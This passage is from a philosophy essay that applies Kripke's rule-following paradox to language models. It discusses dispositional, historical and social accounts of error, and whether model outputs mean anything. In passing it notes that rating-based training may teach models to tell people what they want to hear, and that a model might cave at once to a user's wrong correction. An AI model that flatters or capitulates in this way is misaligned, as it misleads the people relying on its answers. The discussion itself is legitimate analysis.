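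Yamada's good reply to this complaint is that we shouldn't confuse the state of following a rule with what the rule requires. Facts about a person may determine which rule she follows, but the rule "if C, do A" trivially requires A when C holds. Following a rule also doesn't justify conforming to it. An SS officer who follows a rule to kill breaks that rule if he spares someone, but he has no good reason to keep it. If this is right, a dispositional theory needs nothing extra to account for the "should". It only has to pick out the right rule, so its success depends on how it answers the problems of finitude and error.

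### Longer numbers and better conditions

Blackburn replied to the finitude problem by comparing a person's dispositions to the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, though no glass would last long enough to get there. He suggested that a person's dispositions likewise extend to numbers she can't reach, because she would get the answers by repeating procedures she is already disposed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees with Boghossian's objection to this. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but adding the largest numbers might take a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that, she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

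Jared Warren's 2020 theory doesn't need the giant brain. Someone who adds two very long numbers on paper goes column by column, adding two digits and anything she has carried. She may die before she finishes, but she is disposed to take the right step in each column taken separately. Warren says that these linked dispositions give her a *composite disposition* to produce the sum. Yamada instead concedes that nobody can follow the rule for numbers that long, but denies that a person has to be able to follow a rule in every case to understand it. This problem doesn't arise for a small network that accepts only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so the objection that matters there is the one about error.

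Warren answers that objection by counting only some dispositions. Someone means addition by "+" if, in normal situations, she has a general and stable disposition to answer with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink, exhaustion or a mind-bending gas is interfering with her thinking. Her disposition is general if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of such situations. It is stable if the proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as she makes more independent attempts. If she forgets to carry the 1 in the seventeenth step of a long sum, she has made a mistake, because she is stably disposed to carry it.

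This plausibly explains occasional slips by people, who tend to converge on one answer when they recheck their work, but it fits a language model less well. If a model has a fixed two per cent chance of answering 115 on each run, about two per cent of its answers will be wrong however many times it runs. Its disposition to answer 125 is general but, taken literally, not stable. A program that ran the model many times and took the most common answer would meet the condition, but the disposition would then belong to the model and the program together.

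Systematic errors, such as Smith's failure to carry even when rested and sober, are harder for Warren to explain. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, gives a similar case with words. A speaker calls both elms and beeches "elms", even in good light and with a clear head, but accepts that they are different trees and that "elm" names only one of them. She would therefore say that she must be getting some of them wrong. Warren's theory implies that by "elm" she means *elm or beech*, and so gets them all right. One could reply that she is also disposed to defer to people who know about trees. Berg answers that this takes the standard of correctness from outside the speaker and doesn't explain what makes those other people right.

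It is also hard to say what counts as interference. People would answer sums differently without oxygen, yet we don't say that oxygen interferes with their thinking. According to Berg, Warren explains this by appealing to the situations in which human cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, which had plenty of oxygen. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on history, which it had seemed able to do without. If Warren needs this answer, a chance duplicate such as Swampman has no normal conditions, and a snapshot of a person doesn't include the facts that make some of her dispositions count. A dispositionalist who wants to rely only on the present needs some other definition of "normal".

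Berg also constructs a deviant rule that passes the stability test. It requires quaddition on prime-numbered attempts and addition on all the others. Someone who answers 125 to 68 + 57 every time breaks this rule on 25 of her first 100 attempts, 168 of her first 1,000 and 78,498 of her first million. The proportion shrinks towards zero, so by Warren's test her answers fit the prime-number rule as well as they fit addition. Her answers never break the addition rule, but Warren can't choose the rule with the fewest exceptions, because then no answer would ever count as a mistake.

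Even a perfect list of conditions would not answer what Guardo calls the Privilege Argument. A person has dispositions for when she is sober and others for when she is drunk, and she has all of them now. Why should the sober ones determine what she means? Saying that they yield the sum doesn't help, because the sum is the right answer only if she means addition. Guardo grants that Warren may have proved that if the correct use of a word is the one people are disposed to make in these conditions, then people aren't hopelessly wrong about most of their words. But Guardo says Warren still needs a reason to accept the "if" part. The same question arises for a language model that answers 125 to a plain question but 115 when the sum comes at the end of a long and confusing prompt. Its developers could say that they built it for plain questions, but this appeals to their purposes rather than the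 model's state.

In *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, Lane argues that dispositional theories also take for granted what counts as the *same* sign occurring again. To say how someone is disposed to respond to "+", we must first group various marks and sounds as occurrences of "+", and the sceptic can ask what makes that grouping correct.

Henry Jackman thinks Kripke's objections work only against theories that match each word with its own small set of dispositions. On Jackman's *holistic* view, all of a person's dispositions together determine what she means by each word. This gives a better account of Smith. Suppose that after answering 28, Smith would count two rows of nineteen coins, get 38, and cross out the 28. The habit of not carrying then conflicts with many other things Smith is disposed to do, so it makes sense to call that habit the mistake. A person or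 a large language model has many related dispositions, such as to check an answer, explain it and take it back, while a network that only computes sums modulo 113 has none.

A sceptic will reply that the other dispositions fit deviant rules too, since "count" may mean something other than counting. We also face Guardo's question again. If Smith would sometimes trust the written sum and declare the coins miscounted, we need a reason to give more weight to the occasions when Smith would trust the count instead. The holist's best answer is probably that one interpretation makes more sense of Smith overall. But then dispositions alone don't determine which rule Smith follows, because we also need a standard for what makes sense.

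Guardo's later and more drastic solution, in *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* (2025), gives up standards of correctness altogether. Meaning depends on whether people's dispositions agree or, for someone isolated, on whether their own dispositions are stable. On this view, the dispositions recorded in a snapshot of an isolated system might settle everything there is to settle about what the system means. But the system could not make a mistake in the sense that separates following a rule from conforming to one.

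### Addition as the natural way to go on

David Lewis thought that what a person means depends on the world as well as on her dispositions. He accepted the naive reply to Kripke's sceptic, that adding is going on in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding is doing something different. Nothing in the person amounts to an intention to switch, so she means addition. Lewis supported this reply by claiming that adding is objectively more natural than quadding. On his view, the best interpretation of someone's words has to fit how she uses them and, among the candidates that fit, assign the most natural meanings.

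*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) compares the idea to cutting a diamond. A diamond cutter taps a small part of a crystal, and the crystal splits along one of its natural planes. The tap and the crystal's structure together determine where the split runs. Similarly, a person's few thousand sums might pick out addition because reality already has a division there. Burgess can only respond to this suggestion with an "incredulous stare".

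If Lewis is right, we don't need a system's past to exclude quus. A snapshot would include the system's dispositions, and addition would be equally natural whatever the system's history. Boghossian's doubt about mathematical functions would remain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a person knows straight away that 125 fits what she meant by "+", without comparing the naturalness of functions. Lewis could answer that people can know something without knowing what makes it true. But we normally treat people as authorities on what they mean, and it is hard to see why we should if the deep structure of reality helps determine what they mean.

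James Shaw (2023) tries to keep Lewis's insight without the metaphysics. He proposes that people mean addition by "+" because it is the most regular and uniform way to continue their clearly good applications of the sign. He uses "regular" and "uniform" in their everyday senses, and few people would deny that addition is more uniform than quaddition in that sense. But the proposal starts from applications that are already good, and someone who wants to derive correctness from the present state of a system has to explain what makes them good.

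Smith's case also shows that uniformity settles little. The rule "add each column and never carry" has no arbitrary cut-off and treats every column alike, so it is at least as uniform as ordinary addition and arguably simpler. Naturalness may therefore rule out quus, but it gives no reason to say that Smith is adding badly rather than following the other rule well. In the case of the two identical networks, naturalness probably implies that both are adding and both have made an error, including the one whose training rewarded the 5. Anyone who finds that conclusion wrong has a reason to think that the past matters after all.

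### Accepting a rule and acting on it

Unlike dispositional theories, which start from a system's answers, another kind of present-state theory starts from what produces those answers. As Boghossian describes it, a person follows a rule when she is in a state of accepting it, and that state leads to her action in such a way that the rule both explains the action and gives her reason for it. If accepting the rule for addition makes her so nervous that her pen jerks and happens to write the correct answer, 125, she hasn't followed the rule, even though accepting it caused her to write that answer.

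This *guidance view* matches what most people would say about the parrot and the person who both continue 2, 4, 6, 8, which is that the person accepts the rule "add 2" and the parrot accepts no rule. It may also explain error better, because someone can accept a rule and fail to carry it out. If accepting a rule is a present state, then a snapshot of the system includes the difference between following a rule and only conforming to it. The view seems right about what the person is doing, though it may leave some things unexplained.

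Boghossian himself argues that the view leads to a regress. A rule is general, so something has to take the person from the rule to a particular action. In the email case this was an inference. But inference is itself a way of following a rule, so it would need its own state of acceptance, a further inference to apply that state, and so on. The problem remains even if acceptance isn't an explicit intention, since any state with general content seems to need applying. The same problem arises for a rule written into a language model's instructions, because a second rule about how to apply the first would itself need applying.

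Crispin Wright finds a related problem in how people recognise that a rule applies. A chess player who follows the rule "don't castle if your king has moved" can notice that her king has moved without thinking about castling. But suppose the rule is "call a thing 'red' if it is red". To notice that the thing is red, a person must already be able to think of it as red, which is the ability the rule was supposed to help explain. Wright concludes that in such basic cases nothing really guides us.

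Alexander Miller replies that both arguments wrongly add an inference between accepting a rule and acting on it. Someone who has mastered a rule needs no such inference and just acts, which is what Wittgenstein meant by following a rule blindly. This seems true to experience, since a fluent adder doesn't reason from the rule for addition to the next digit. His reply also stops the regress at its first step.

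Miller says an immediate application of a rule differs from a reflex because the person has been trained in a practice or custom of following such rules, and he doesn't think we can describe that training without mentioning rules. So the best-known reply to the regress on behalf of guidance gives a role to the past and to other people. A defender of the present-state view could agree that rules are applied immediately but treat training as merely the usual way to acquire that ability, since an untrained duplicate would act just as immediately. The defender would then have to say what in the duplicate's present state makes its response an application of the rule for addition, which was the sceptic's original question.

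### A machine that fell from the sky

Machines look like the best case for the present-state view, because we can often describe their workings completely. Kripke argued in a 1984 lecture that even machines don't have the required facts inside them. Burgess, who worked from a transcript, explains that Kripke's target was *functionalism*, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of. On one version, the brain runs a program, and multiplying in your head means running the part that multiplies.

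Kripke asks what makes part of a program a multiplying part. The part can't qualify by always giving the product, because no physical machine always does. Kripke points out that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add but cannot multiply in general, and real machines also wear out. Burgess defines *nultiplication* as a function that gives the product for numbers below some N and 0 otherwise. N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe, so every multiplication anyone will ever do also fits nultiplication.

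The natural response is that the machine would give the product if it didn't break down. Kripke's answer, which Burgess regards as the most important point in the lecture, is that "is malfunctioning" does not describe a physical property, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do. We can say only that a machine is malfunctioning *considered as* running a particular program. The calculator that shows 135 for 68 + 57 is malfunctioning if we consider it as an adding machine, but not if we consider it as running a program that gives 135 for that pair. An engineer who traced every circuit would know how the calculator produces 135, but would still have to ask what it is for to tell whether it is malfunctioning.

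We can usually tell whether a machine has broken down because somebody built it for a purpose. Kripke asks us to imagine a machine that fell from the sky. Its parts are all there, but nothing about them marks one outcome as a breakdown and another as normal running. Functionalists who think that nobody designed the brain face the same problem with brains. A trained network is an easier case because it has designers, but their purposes aren't in its weights.

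Some philosophers think that Kripke overestimated the problem. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual account of how physical machines compute functions can answer him without circular reasoning. One could try to do this by specifying, in purely physical terms and without mentioning a purpose, the conditions under which a machine's outputs determine its function. For instance, a calculator's function might be whatever matches its outputs between 0 and 40 degrees with a charged battery. But this definition makes 135 the correct output of the flawed calculator's function, and someone has to choose the temperature range.

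Philosophers of computing disagree about whether a machine can make mistakes of its own. Tucker (2018) holds that any good theory of computation must explain *miscomputation*, which he distinguishes from failures such as a broken battery. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, replies that there are only hardware problems and programming errors. If Dewhurst is right, the present-state view could still claim that a snapshot settles what a machine computes, while giving up the claim that it settles whether an output is an error. People would call an output an error when it was not what the machine's makers or users wanted. This seems right for the calculator but less attractive for people, because Smith can be wrong about 19 + 19 even if nobody built Smith for a purpose and nobody is relying on the answer.

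### Taking rules as basic

Many philosophers conclude from these failures that no more basic fact makes it true that someone follows a rule. On this view, called *non-reductionism*, the shopkeeper really is adding, but no set of facts that leaves out meanings, intentions and rules amounts to her adding, whether those facts are about her neurons, her schooling or her neighbours.

Kripke considered a version of this on which meaning addition by "plus" is a primitive state, unlike any sensation or disposition. He called this a desperate move that leaves the state completely mysterious, and he could not see how a finite state could avoid a quus-like interpretation. Colin McGinn, a British philosopher, replied that the sceptic's argument assumes that facts about meaning must reduce to other facts. Boghossian agrees that Kripke needed to show what is wrong with irreducible facts about meaning,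 and thinks he didn't. McDowell's point that understanding a sign doesn't always mean interpreting it also bears on Kripke's complaint about quus-like interpretations, because a state that needs no interpretation can't be given a quus-like one.

Non-reductionists disagree about whether two individuals could be alike in every other respect and still follow different rules. Child thinks a non-reductionist can deny that they could. Boghossian has argued from the finitude problem that, if people mean anything definite, facts of other kinds don't determine what they mean. Anandi Hattiangadi goes further in *Quadders and Zombies* (2024), arguing that physical duplicates of us could mean quaddition by "plus". If their past and surroundings also match ours, her argument counts as much against the history and practice views as against the present-state view.

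Suppose an inspector checks every weight in a network and finds nothing that makes the answer 5 a mistake. A defender of the history view will tell her to look in the training records. A non-reductionist expects her to find nothing there either, if the records contain only inputs, outputs and adjustments to numbers. Saying that the training *corrected* the network's sums already describes the training in terms of a rule.

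The past and other people can still matter. Verheggen is a non-reductionist who thinks that every speaker must have conversations with someone else about a shared world, but that doing so doesn't guarantee that they mean anything. She could therefore say that a network follows no rule if it only does sums modulo 113. If a system did have conversations with people about a world it shared with them, she would have no further list of facts that could show whether it meant addition by "+".

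## Whether language models have the right past and surroundings

In 2004, Proudfoot concluded that most future robots, and perhaps all of them, would not reason or use language because they would lack the appropriate history and environment. Nothing on the scale of today's language models existed then. Long training adjusts these models' weights whenever their answers fall short, and they then talk with people about shopping, law and the weather. Her forecast may have turned out false, depending on which histories and environments count as appropriate. Most philosophers who have applied such theories to language models ask whether the models represent or mean anything, rather than whether they follow rules. Their arguments still bear on rules, because representing, meaning and following a rule all require a standard by which the model can go wrong.

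### Training as a kind of selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is a form of artificial selection. During pretraining, the *loss* measures how far the model's predictions fall short of the actual text. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, so arrangements of weights that predict well tend to last and others disappear. On their account, the function of an arrangement is whatever it did to reduce the loss, much as the function of a hoverfly's turning mechanism is what it did to help earlier males catch females.

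Mutations are random, whereas the training procedure calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and then makes it. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right, because Millikan's explanation of the fly's mechanism would still hold if mutations had been biased towards useful changes.

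Natural selection needs a population in which some individuals leave more offspring than others. Ordinary training has no such population, since it changes one set of weights again and again. It is closer to what happened to Dretske's rat, which learned to press a bar when a light was on. Selection in the stricter sense happens when a developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the best. But the history view doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution, because Shea treats learning from feedback as a separate source of functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also rely mainly on learning, and find it less clear that models undergo the relevant kind of selection.

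A trained model plausibly has some function, but it's harder to say which. If its weights are as they are because they predicted text, perhaps its only function is to predict text. In that case, 115 would be the right answer to 68 + 57 wherever a writer was likely to put 115.

### Predicting text and getting things right

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while few people hear about it, and most still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A language model that nobody has retrained does the same. Its answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to produce the most likely next word. To tell whether the model had made a mistake, an inspector would first have to know which task it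 was performing.

Williams uses Shea's theory to identify a language model's task, and concludes that the task depends on the stage of training. In pretraining, the feedback measures only how well the model's prediction matched the next word in the text. True continuations are often likely, but when the most likely continuation is false, pretraining favours it. The task of a model that has only been pretrained is therefore to produce likely text.

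Williams concludes that models trained on human ratings, unlike those that have only been pretrained, can have the task of giving appropriate and true answers. In this training, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the procedure adjusts the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. If the raters mark an answer down because it is false, its falsity helps explain why the model stops giving it. Williams therefore objects to how Chen and colleagues (2023) graded an experiment in which they altered activity inside two models and counted how often the models then named the right country for a city. Both models had only been pretrained, so Williams argues that the researchers should have counted likely answers rather than true ones.

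Coelho Mollo and Millière also give the main role to human ratings. They distinguish a model's *proximate* function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from the *ultimate* functions it performs by doing so. Developers commonly ask raters to reward truthfulness, and whether an answer is truthful depends on the world as well as on the text. The model therefore acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements, and it fails at that function when it produces a false one. It can have this function without succeeding often. Prey animals react to many predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them little harm, but their alarms are still about predators.

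The weak point in this argument is its reliance on raters, who can reward only what seems true to them. If most of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". Goldstein and Levinstein describe the later stage of training as teaching models "to tell people what they want to hear", and that might be the function this training gives them. The argument is stronger for arithmetic, where developers can compute the sum with a program and reward the model only if its answer matches. A model trained this way answers 125 because such answers were correct in training, whether or not anybody liked them.

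Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that pretraining gives a model no function that concerns the world. A model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose words stood for nothing would still learn to continue its texts impressively. But Grindrod doesn't think human ratings can supply such a function. Models owed their impressive performance to pretraining, and it would be odd if training on ratings, a fairly marginal procedure, determined whether a model represents the world.

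This objection is out of date, because post-training has accounted for a growing share of capability gains since early 2025. It was doubtful even when post-training contributed little. The history view is concerned with which outcomes the feedback favoured, not how much it improved performance. A child who has slowly learned to recite the numbers up to a hundred may need only an afternoon to learn to count apples with them, but the afternoon's lesson is what connects the numbers to apples.

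Goldstein and Levinstein think that pretraining may be enough. Some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the next word of a physics textbook, so training a model to predict words can select for the ability to keep track of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar argument only for narrow subjects such as board games, where learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the moves in a recorded game. Williams agrees that a pretrained model might track the facts as a step towards predicting text, but doesn't think this would change the model's overall task. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, the model might identify the real capital and then predict a different answer.

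Part of a pretrained model might likewise compute the correct sum, 125, while the whole model, continuing a careless pupil's homework, correctly predicts that the pupil will write 115. The part and the whole would then have different standards, just as a hoverfly conforms to one rule as a means of conforming to another. Goldstein and Levinstein's argument makes it plausible that pretraining gives parts of a model functions that concern the world. But 115 is a mistake by the whole model only if the model has had some later feedback or an instruction to add.

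### Whether a model's words mean anything

An answer can be true only if it means something. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's answers mean nothing. They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would still judge that she said something false. If she did, the meaning of "bat" here depends on what she intended, even though another reading would make her sentence true.

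These intentions don't have to be conscious or put into words. Sita only needs separate concepts for the animal and the sports equipment, one of which explains why she spoke. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing comparable. Before the model processes a text, a program splits it into pieces and gives each piece a number, and "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Training then teaches the model to predict such pieces, so if it has any beliefs, they are about which pieces tend to occur together.

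The point about numbers is correct for the model's input but not for its later processing. As Grindrod explains, current models repeatedly replace the list of numbers that stands for each word with a new list that reflects the words around it. "Bank" therefore ends up with different numbers in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these numbers aren't intentions, but they need a further argument, since they allow that an intention can consist in an internal state that explains what someone says.

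Other philosophers think facts outside the speaker fix what words refer to, so the speaker's intentions aren't needed. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) give the example of a student who reads on an unreliable webpage that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was actually proved by Gödel. The student knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she says something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. The words in a model's training text also have a history of meaningful use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Kripke, that a speaker borrows a name only if she intends to use it as others did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. This shows that an intention can break a word's link with its past, but not that an intention is needed to keep the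 link when nobody has tried to break it.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) tell the story of Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application after a neural network gives her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number a measure of creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's roughly 150,000 connections, which don't help, and then explains that the network learned to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. The same program might have learned to predict people's favourite films if it had been trained on other data. Cappelen and Dever hold that philosophers should use causes outside an AI system to explain what its outputs are about. In their account of names, a system can refer to the main source of the information it received in training.

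Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people share the name "Muhammad". They argue that if a famous boxer is the main source of the training text containing the name, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. The contextual numbers may also help here, because they would be different for "Muhammad" in a letter about a loan and in a report of a fight. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object more generally that everything has causes, and most effects don't represent their causes. This is a serious problem for a theory based on causes alone. Selected functions are meant to solve it, which is one reason to add the kind of history that Williams describes.

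They also argue against Lederman and Mahowald's (2024) proposal that a model's outputs get their meaning from human texts much as a photocopy of a book does. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and give the same outputs, so they conclude that models must be sensitive to statistics and not to meaning. But a defender of the history view can accept all this and say that the two models have different functions despite their identical weights, like the two networks that both answer 5 to 68 + 57. On this view, the weights don't settle what the outputs mean, but the outputs could still have meaning.

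According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a language model's outputs can seem meaningful even if they aren't, because readers treat them as if a competent speaker had produced them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and reads that a bat can, they will take "bat" to mean the animal because that makes the answer useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this *ersatz* meaning and accept that people can gain knowledge by relying on it.

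Grindrod offers a different explanation, in which the history that matters is mainly that of the words. The British philosopher Gareth Evans distinguished *producers* of a name, who deal with the thing it names and can add to what people know about it, from *consumers*, who pick up the name and the information that goes with it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. In Millikan's theory of language, words also have selected functions, because people keep reproducing a word when it is useful to both speakers and hearers. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell a word, the trail has no such function, because the word's past usefulness doesn't explain why the trail is there. That usefulness does help explain why a model produces the word, because the model learned from how people used it.

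Grindrod's account seems to explain better than ersatz meaning does why a model that answers "115" to 68 + 57 has said something false. On his account, the figures "115" have their meaning because of how generations of people used them. That use gives other people a standard for judging the answer, just as the shop's customers had one for judging the faulty calculator. But it doesn't show that the model treats it as a standard, so the account makes it no easier to establish that the model follows rules.

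### One training and thousands of copies

A company trains a model once and then runs it on many machines. Each machine may load its own copy of the weights, and a copy that started a minute ago has never received any feedback. If Swampman means nothing by his words because he has never learned anything, perhaps this copy follows no rule either.

However, the copy resembles the original because a program copied it, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence. If training had produced different weights, the copy would have had those weights instead. The copy therefore answers 125 because feedback during the original's training favoured such answers. On Millikan's account, a hoverfly that emerged this morning already has a rule to conform to, even though he has never chased a female. By contrast, the network produced by a disk failure has the same weights as the trained networks by chance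 rather than through training.

A copied model differs from offspring because it gets what the original learned, whereas the pups of a rat that has learned to avoid soap inherit only the ability to learn such things. Shea's condition for learned functions also refers to the system that received the feedback, so a strict reader could say that the copy is a different system and has no learned function of its own. That would be hard to accept, because if a scientist could copy the trained rat's brain exactly, the copy would press the bar in response to the light because the original had got food that way, and a press in the dark would look like the same error in both.

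We can also avoid the question by treating the trained model, rather than the model as it runs in one conversation, as the follower of the rule. A thousand copies are then one learner acting in a thousand places, and the past belongs to it directly. This works less well on the practice view, because a copy can inherit what the original learned without thereby becoming answerable for what other copies have since said. For example, a shop's assistant model might quote a customer £1.25 in one conversation and £1.15 for the same goods in another. A shopkeeper who did this would have to withdraw one of the prices. But the second conversation contains no record of the first, so the model has nothing there to withdraw, and the customer will take the matter up with the shop.

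Copies of a language model cannot provide a community for one another simply by agreeing. Wittgenstein describes someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. Asking a thousand copies of a model for 68 + 57 can expose a random slip, but if the weights make the wrong answer 115 likely, most of the copies will give it, and none will be an independent check on the others.

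Some ways of passing on an ability do not preserve the standard that goes with it. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. If the large model wrongly answers 115 to an addition problem, the small one may learn to give the same answer. If the developers had copied the large model's weights instead, that answer would still be a mistake. But in distillation, the small model's own training feedback favoured 115, so the answer is correct by the standard of that feedback, even though the developers wanted a model that adds.

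A copy may also have a new use. A school could instruct one to play Smith, who never carries when adding, so that pupils can practise spotting the error. Asked for 19 + 19, the copy answers 28, which is wrong by the standard that comes from training on sums but right by the school's instructions. The history view can account for this if training also rewarded the model for following instructions. The model's past then supports a more general rule, that it should add correctly unless someone has given it a good reason not to.

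### Correction while the weights stay fixed

Suppose a user asks for 68 + 57, the model answers 115, and the user objects. The model works through the columns, gives 125, and uses that figure for the rest of the conversation. The objection has changed the text the model processes but not its weights. It has no effect after the conversation ends unless a memory file records it or the developer uses the conversation to train a later model, so the next user may get 115 again.

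Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can learn within a conversation. A user might list some colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them, and the model may give the right codes for colours that weren't on the list. They cite research that compares this to a short course of training, although the model's weights don't change. If they are right, the model can acquire a function that lasts only as long as the conversation. They admit that this is quite unlike the human case.

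The fact that a correction affects the model only briefly isn't a good reason to exclude the model from a practice. A shopkeeper who can't form new memories after a brain injury might still add up bills, see her mistake when a customer points it out, and cross out the total, even though she would forget it all by the next day. It would be strange to say that she no longer follows the rule for addition. She learned the rule before her injury, when corrections could still have a lasting effect, but a model also has such a period, during post-training.

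How the model responds to a bad objection matters more. If the user had insisted on 135 and the model had agreed at once, its earlier change from 115 to 125 would look like giving way to the user. In Pettit's story, people who disagree assume they are aiming at the same thing and look for what has misled one of them. The model would come closer to this if it stuck to 125, showed its working and asked how the user got 135.

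Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that no response by the model could be enough for it to follow a rule. People and models do communicate, but people supply all the norms. Three conditions define this asymmetry: only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what follows from an answer, and an answer counts for something only if people take it up. On this view, when the model gives up 115, it doesn't withdraw a commitment, because it never made one. Fenoglio follows Brandom in holding that a commitment requires a position among others who can challenge and penalise the speaker. Because the model lacks this position rather than some ability, no improvement in its behaviour would enable it to make a commitment.

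The argument seems to depend mostly on the claim about accountability. Models often correct people, as when a model used as a tutor tells Smith that 28 is wrong and Smith crosses it out. Fenoglio can reply that the correction counts only because Smith or the school accepts it, but a human teacher's correction also achieves nothing if everyone ignores it. The clearer difference is that a teacher has to answer for her mistakes and may lose her pupils' trust or her job.

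A model might seem to answer for its mistakes when it loses a permission. If a firm lets an AI agent approve refunds and revokes that permission after reviewing a series of bad decisions, this looks like withdrawing an entitlement. Fenoglio would reply that the firm and its customers bear the costs, and that people set up and run the arrangement. That is true of current systems, but it is less clear that Brandom's account requires a participant to have something to lose, since it rests on participants treating one another as committed and entitled. A better reason to doubt that the agent answers for its mistakes is that it doesn't hold anyone else to their commitments.

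Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the position they now lack. If they could, two copies of a model with identical weights might differ in whether they had commitments, because only one worked in an institution that treated it as a participant. This is the social form of the constitutive reading of the claim about snapshots. The asymmetry would also be less permanent than the argument makes it seem, because people could change it without changing the models.

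### Training on a written rule

A model trained on examples and ratings has to pick up a standard from individual cases. In December 2024, OpenAI described another method, *deliberative alignment*, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers gave a model a user's request and the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, and the model produced reasoning that referred to the policy and then an answer. A grading model that also had the policy scored the results, and the developers kept the good ones. They then removed the policy from the requests and trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. In a final stage of training by reward, the grading model scored the answers without seeing the reasoning.

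This comes closer to the guidance view than ordinary ratings do, because the rule appears in the model's reasoning before the answer. On that view, someone follows a rule when their acceptance of it leads them to act and gives them their reason. But the model still has to apply the general policy to the particular request, which is the step that led to Boghossian's regress. The last stage of training is also a reason for caution, because reasoning that misstated the policy would have earned the same reward if it led to an acceptable answer.

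On the history view, the method gives a model an unusually explicit past, because a written rule helped produce and grade its training examples. But the conflicts that arise in simpler cases remain. If the grading model consistently misread a sentence of the policy, the feedback would favour the misreading, and the trained model would be correct according to the feedback but not the policy.

OpenAI also publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how it wants its models to behave. A developer could train a model to recall such a document and also try to teach it why the principles matter.

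Knowing the reason for a rule can help someone apply it to a new case. For example, a shop may require totals to be exact to the penny so that customers aren't overcharged. An assistant who knows this can see that giving a customer a rough estimate for a week's food doesn't break the rule. The reason also counts against deviant versions of the rule, such as one that lapses for bills above £500, because customers could be overcharged on large bills too. Reasons give a learner more guidance than a list of approved answers, but they don't solve the original puzzle, because Kripke's sceptic would ask what "overcharged" meant in the past.

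A model might still learn a reason only as something to say when asked, just as Smith might explain carrying perfectly and go on writing 28. Using the reason to go against its own habits would be more impressive. For example, a model whose training had mistakenly rewarded rounded bills might reject a rounded total because the customer would pay too much. It would then be judging the total by the purpose of the rule rather than by the feedback from its training, which treated rounded totals as correct.

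## What tests and inspection of weights can establish

Developers would normally test an assistant model to find out whether it adds exactly or rounds its totals. Suppose every price in their test is a multiple of ten pence. Rounding to the nearest ten pence then leaves every total unchanged, so a perfect score fits both rules. Adding a bill for 68 and 57 pence would distinguish the two, but some quus-like rule, which differs from addition only in untested cases, will fit the longer test as well. Developers might learn more by inspecting the model's weights, if someone can interpret them.

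### Testing for abstraction and recursion

Researchers often test a model on examples unlike those in its training. Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to such tests and add that some supposedly unfamiliar examples stay close to the training material. They propose testing two capacities instead. *Abstraction* means replacing the particular numbers in a problem with variables to get a function that applies to other numbers. *Recursion* means applying a procedure to its own result, as many times as the problem requires.

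One test of abstraction paired 214 school word problems with new problems that had the same structure but a different story. In one pair, a woman has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In the matching problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks a day, uses 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model had to write a formula for the first problem, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply it to the second. Two models from the Qwen3 family got 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of the second problems right when they solved them directly. When they had to use their own formulas, the larger model got 86.9 per cent right and the smaller one 72.0.

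Writing the right formula did not guarantee using it correctly. The larger model wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems. It correctly answered 181 of the paired problems when they used ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers extended the range of the numbers.

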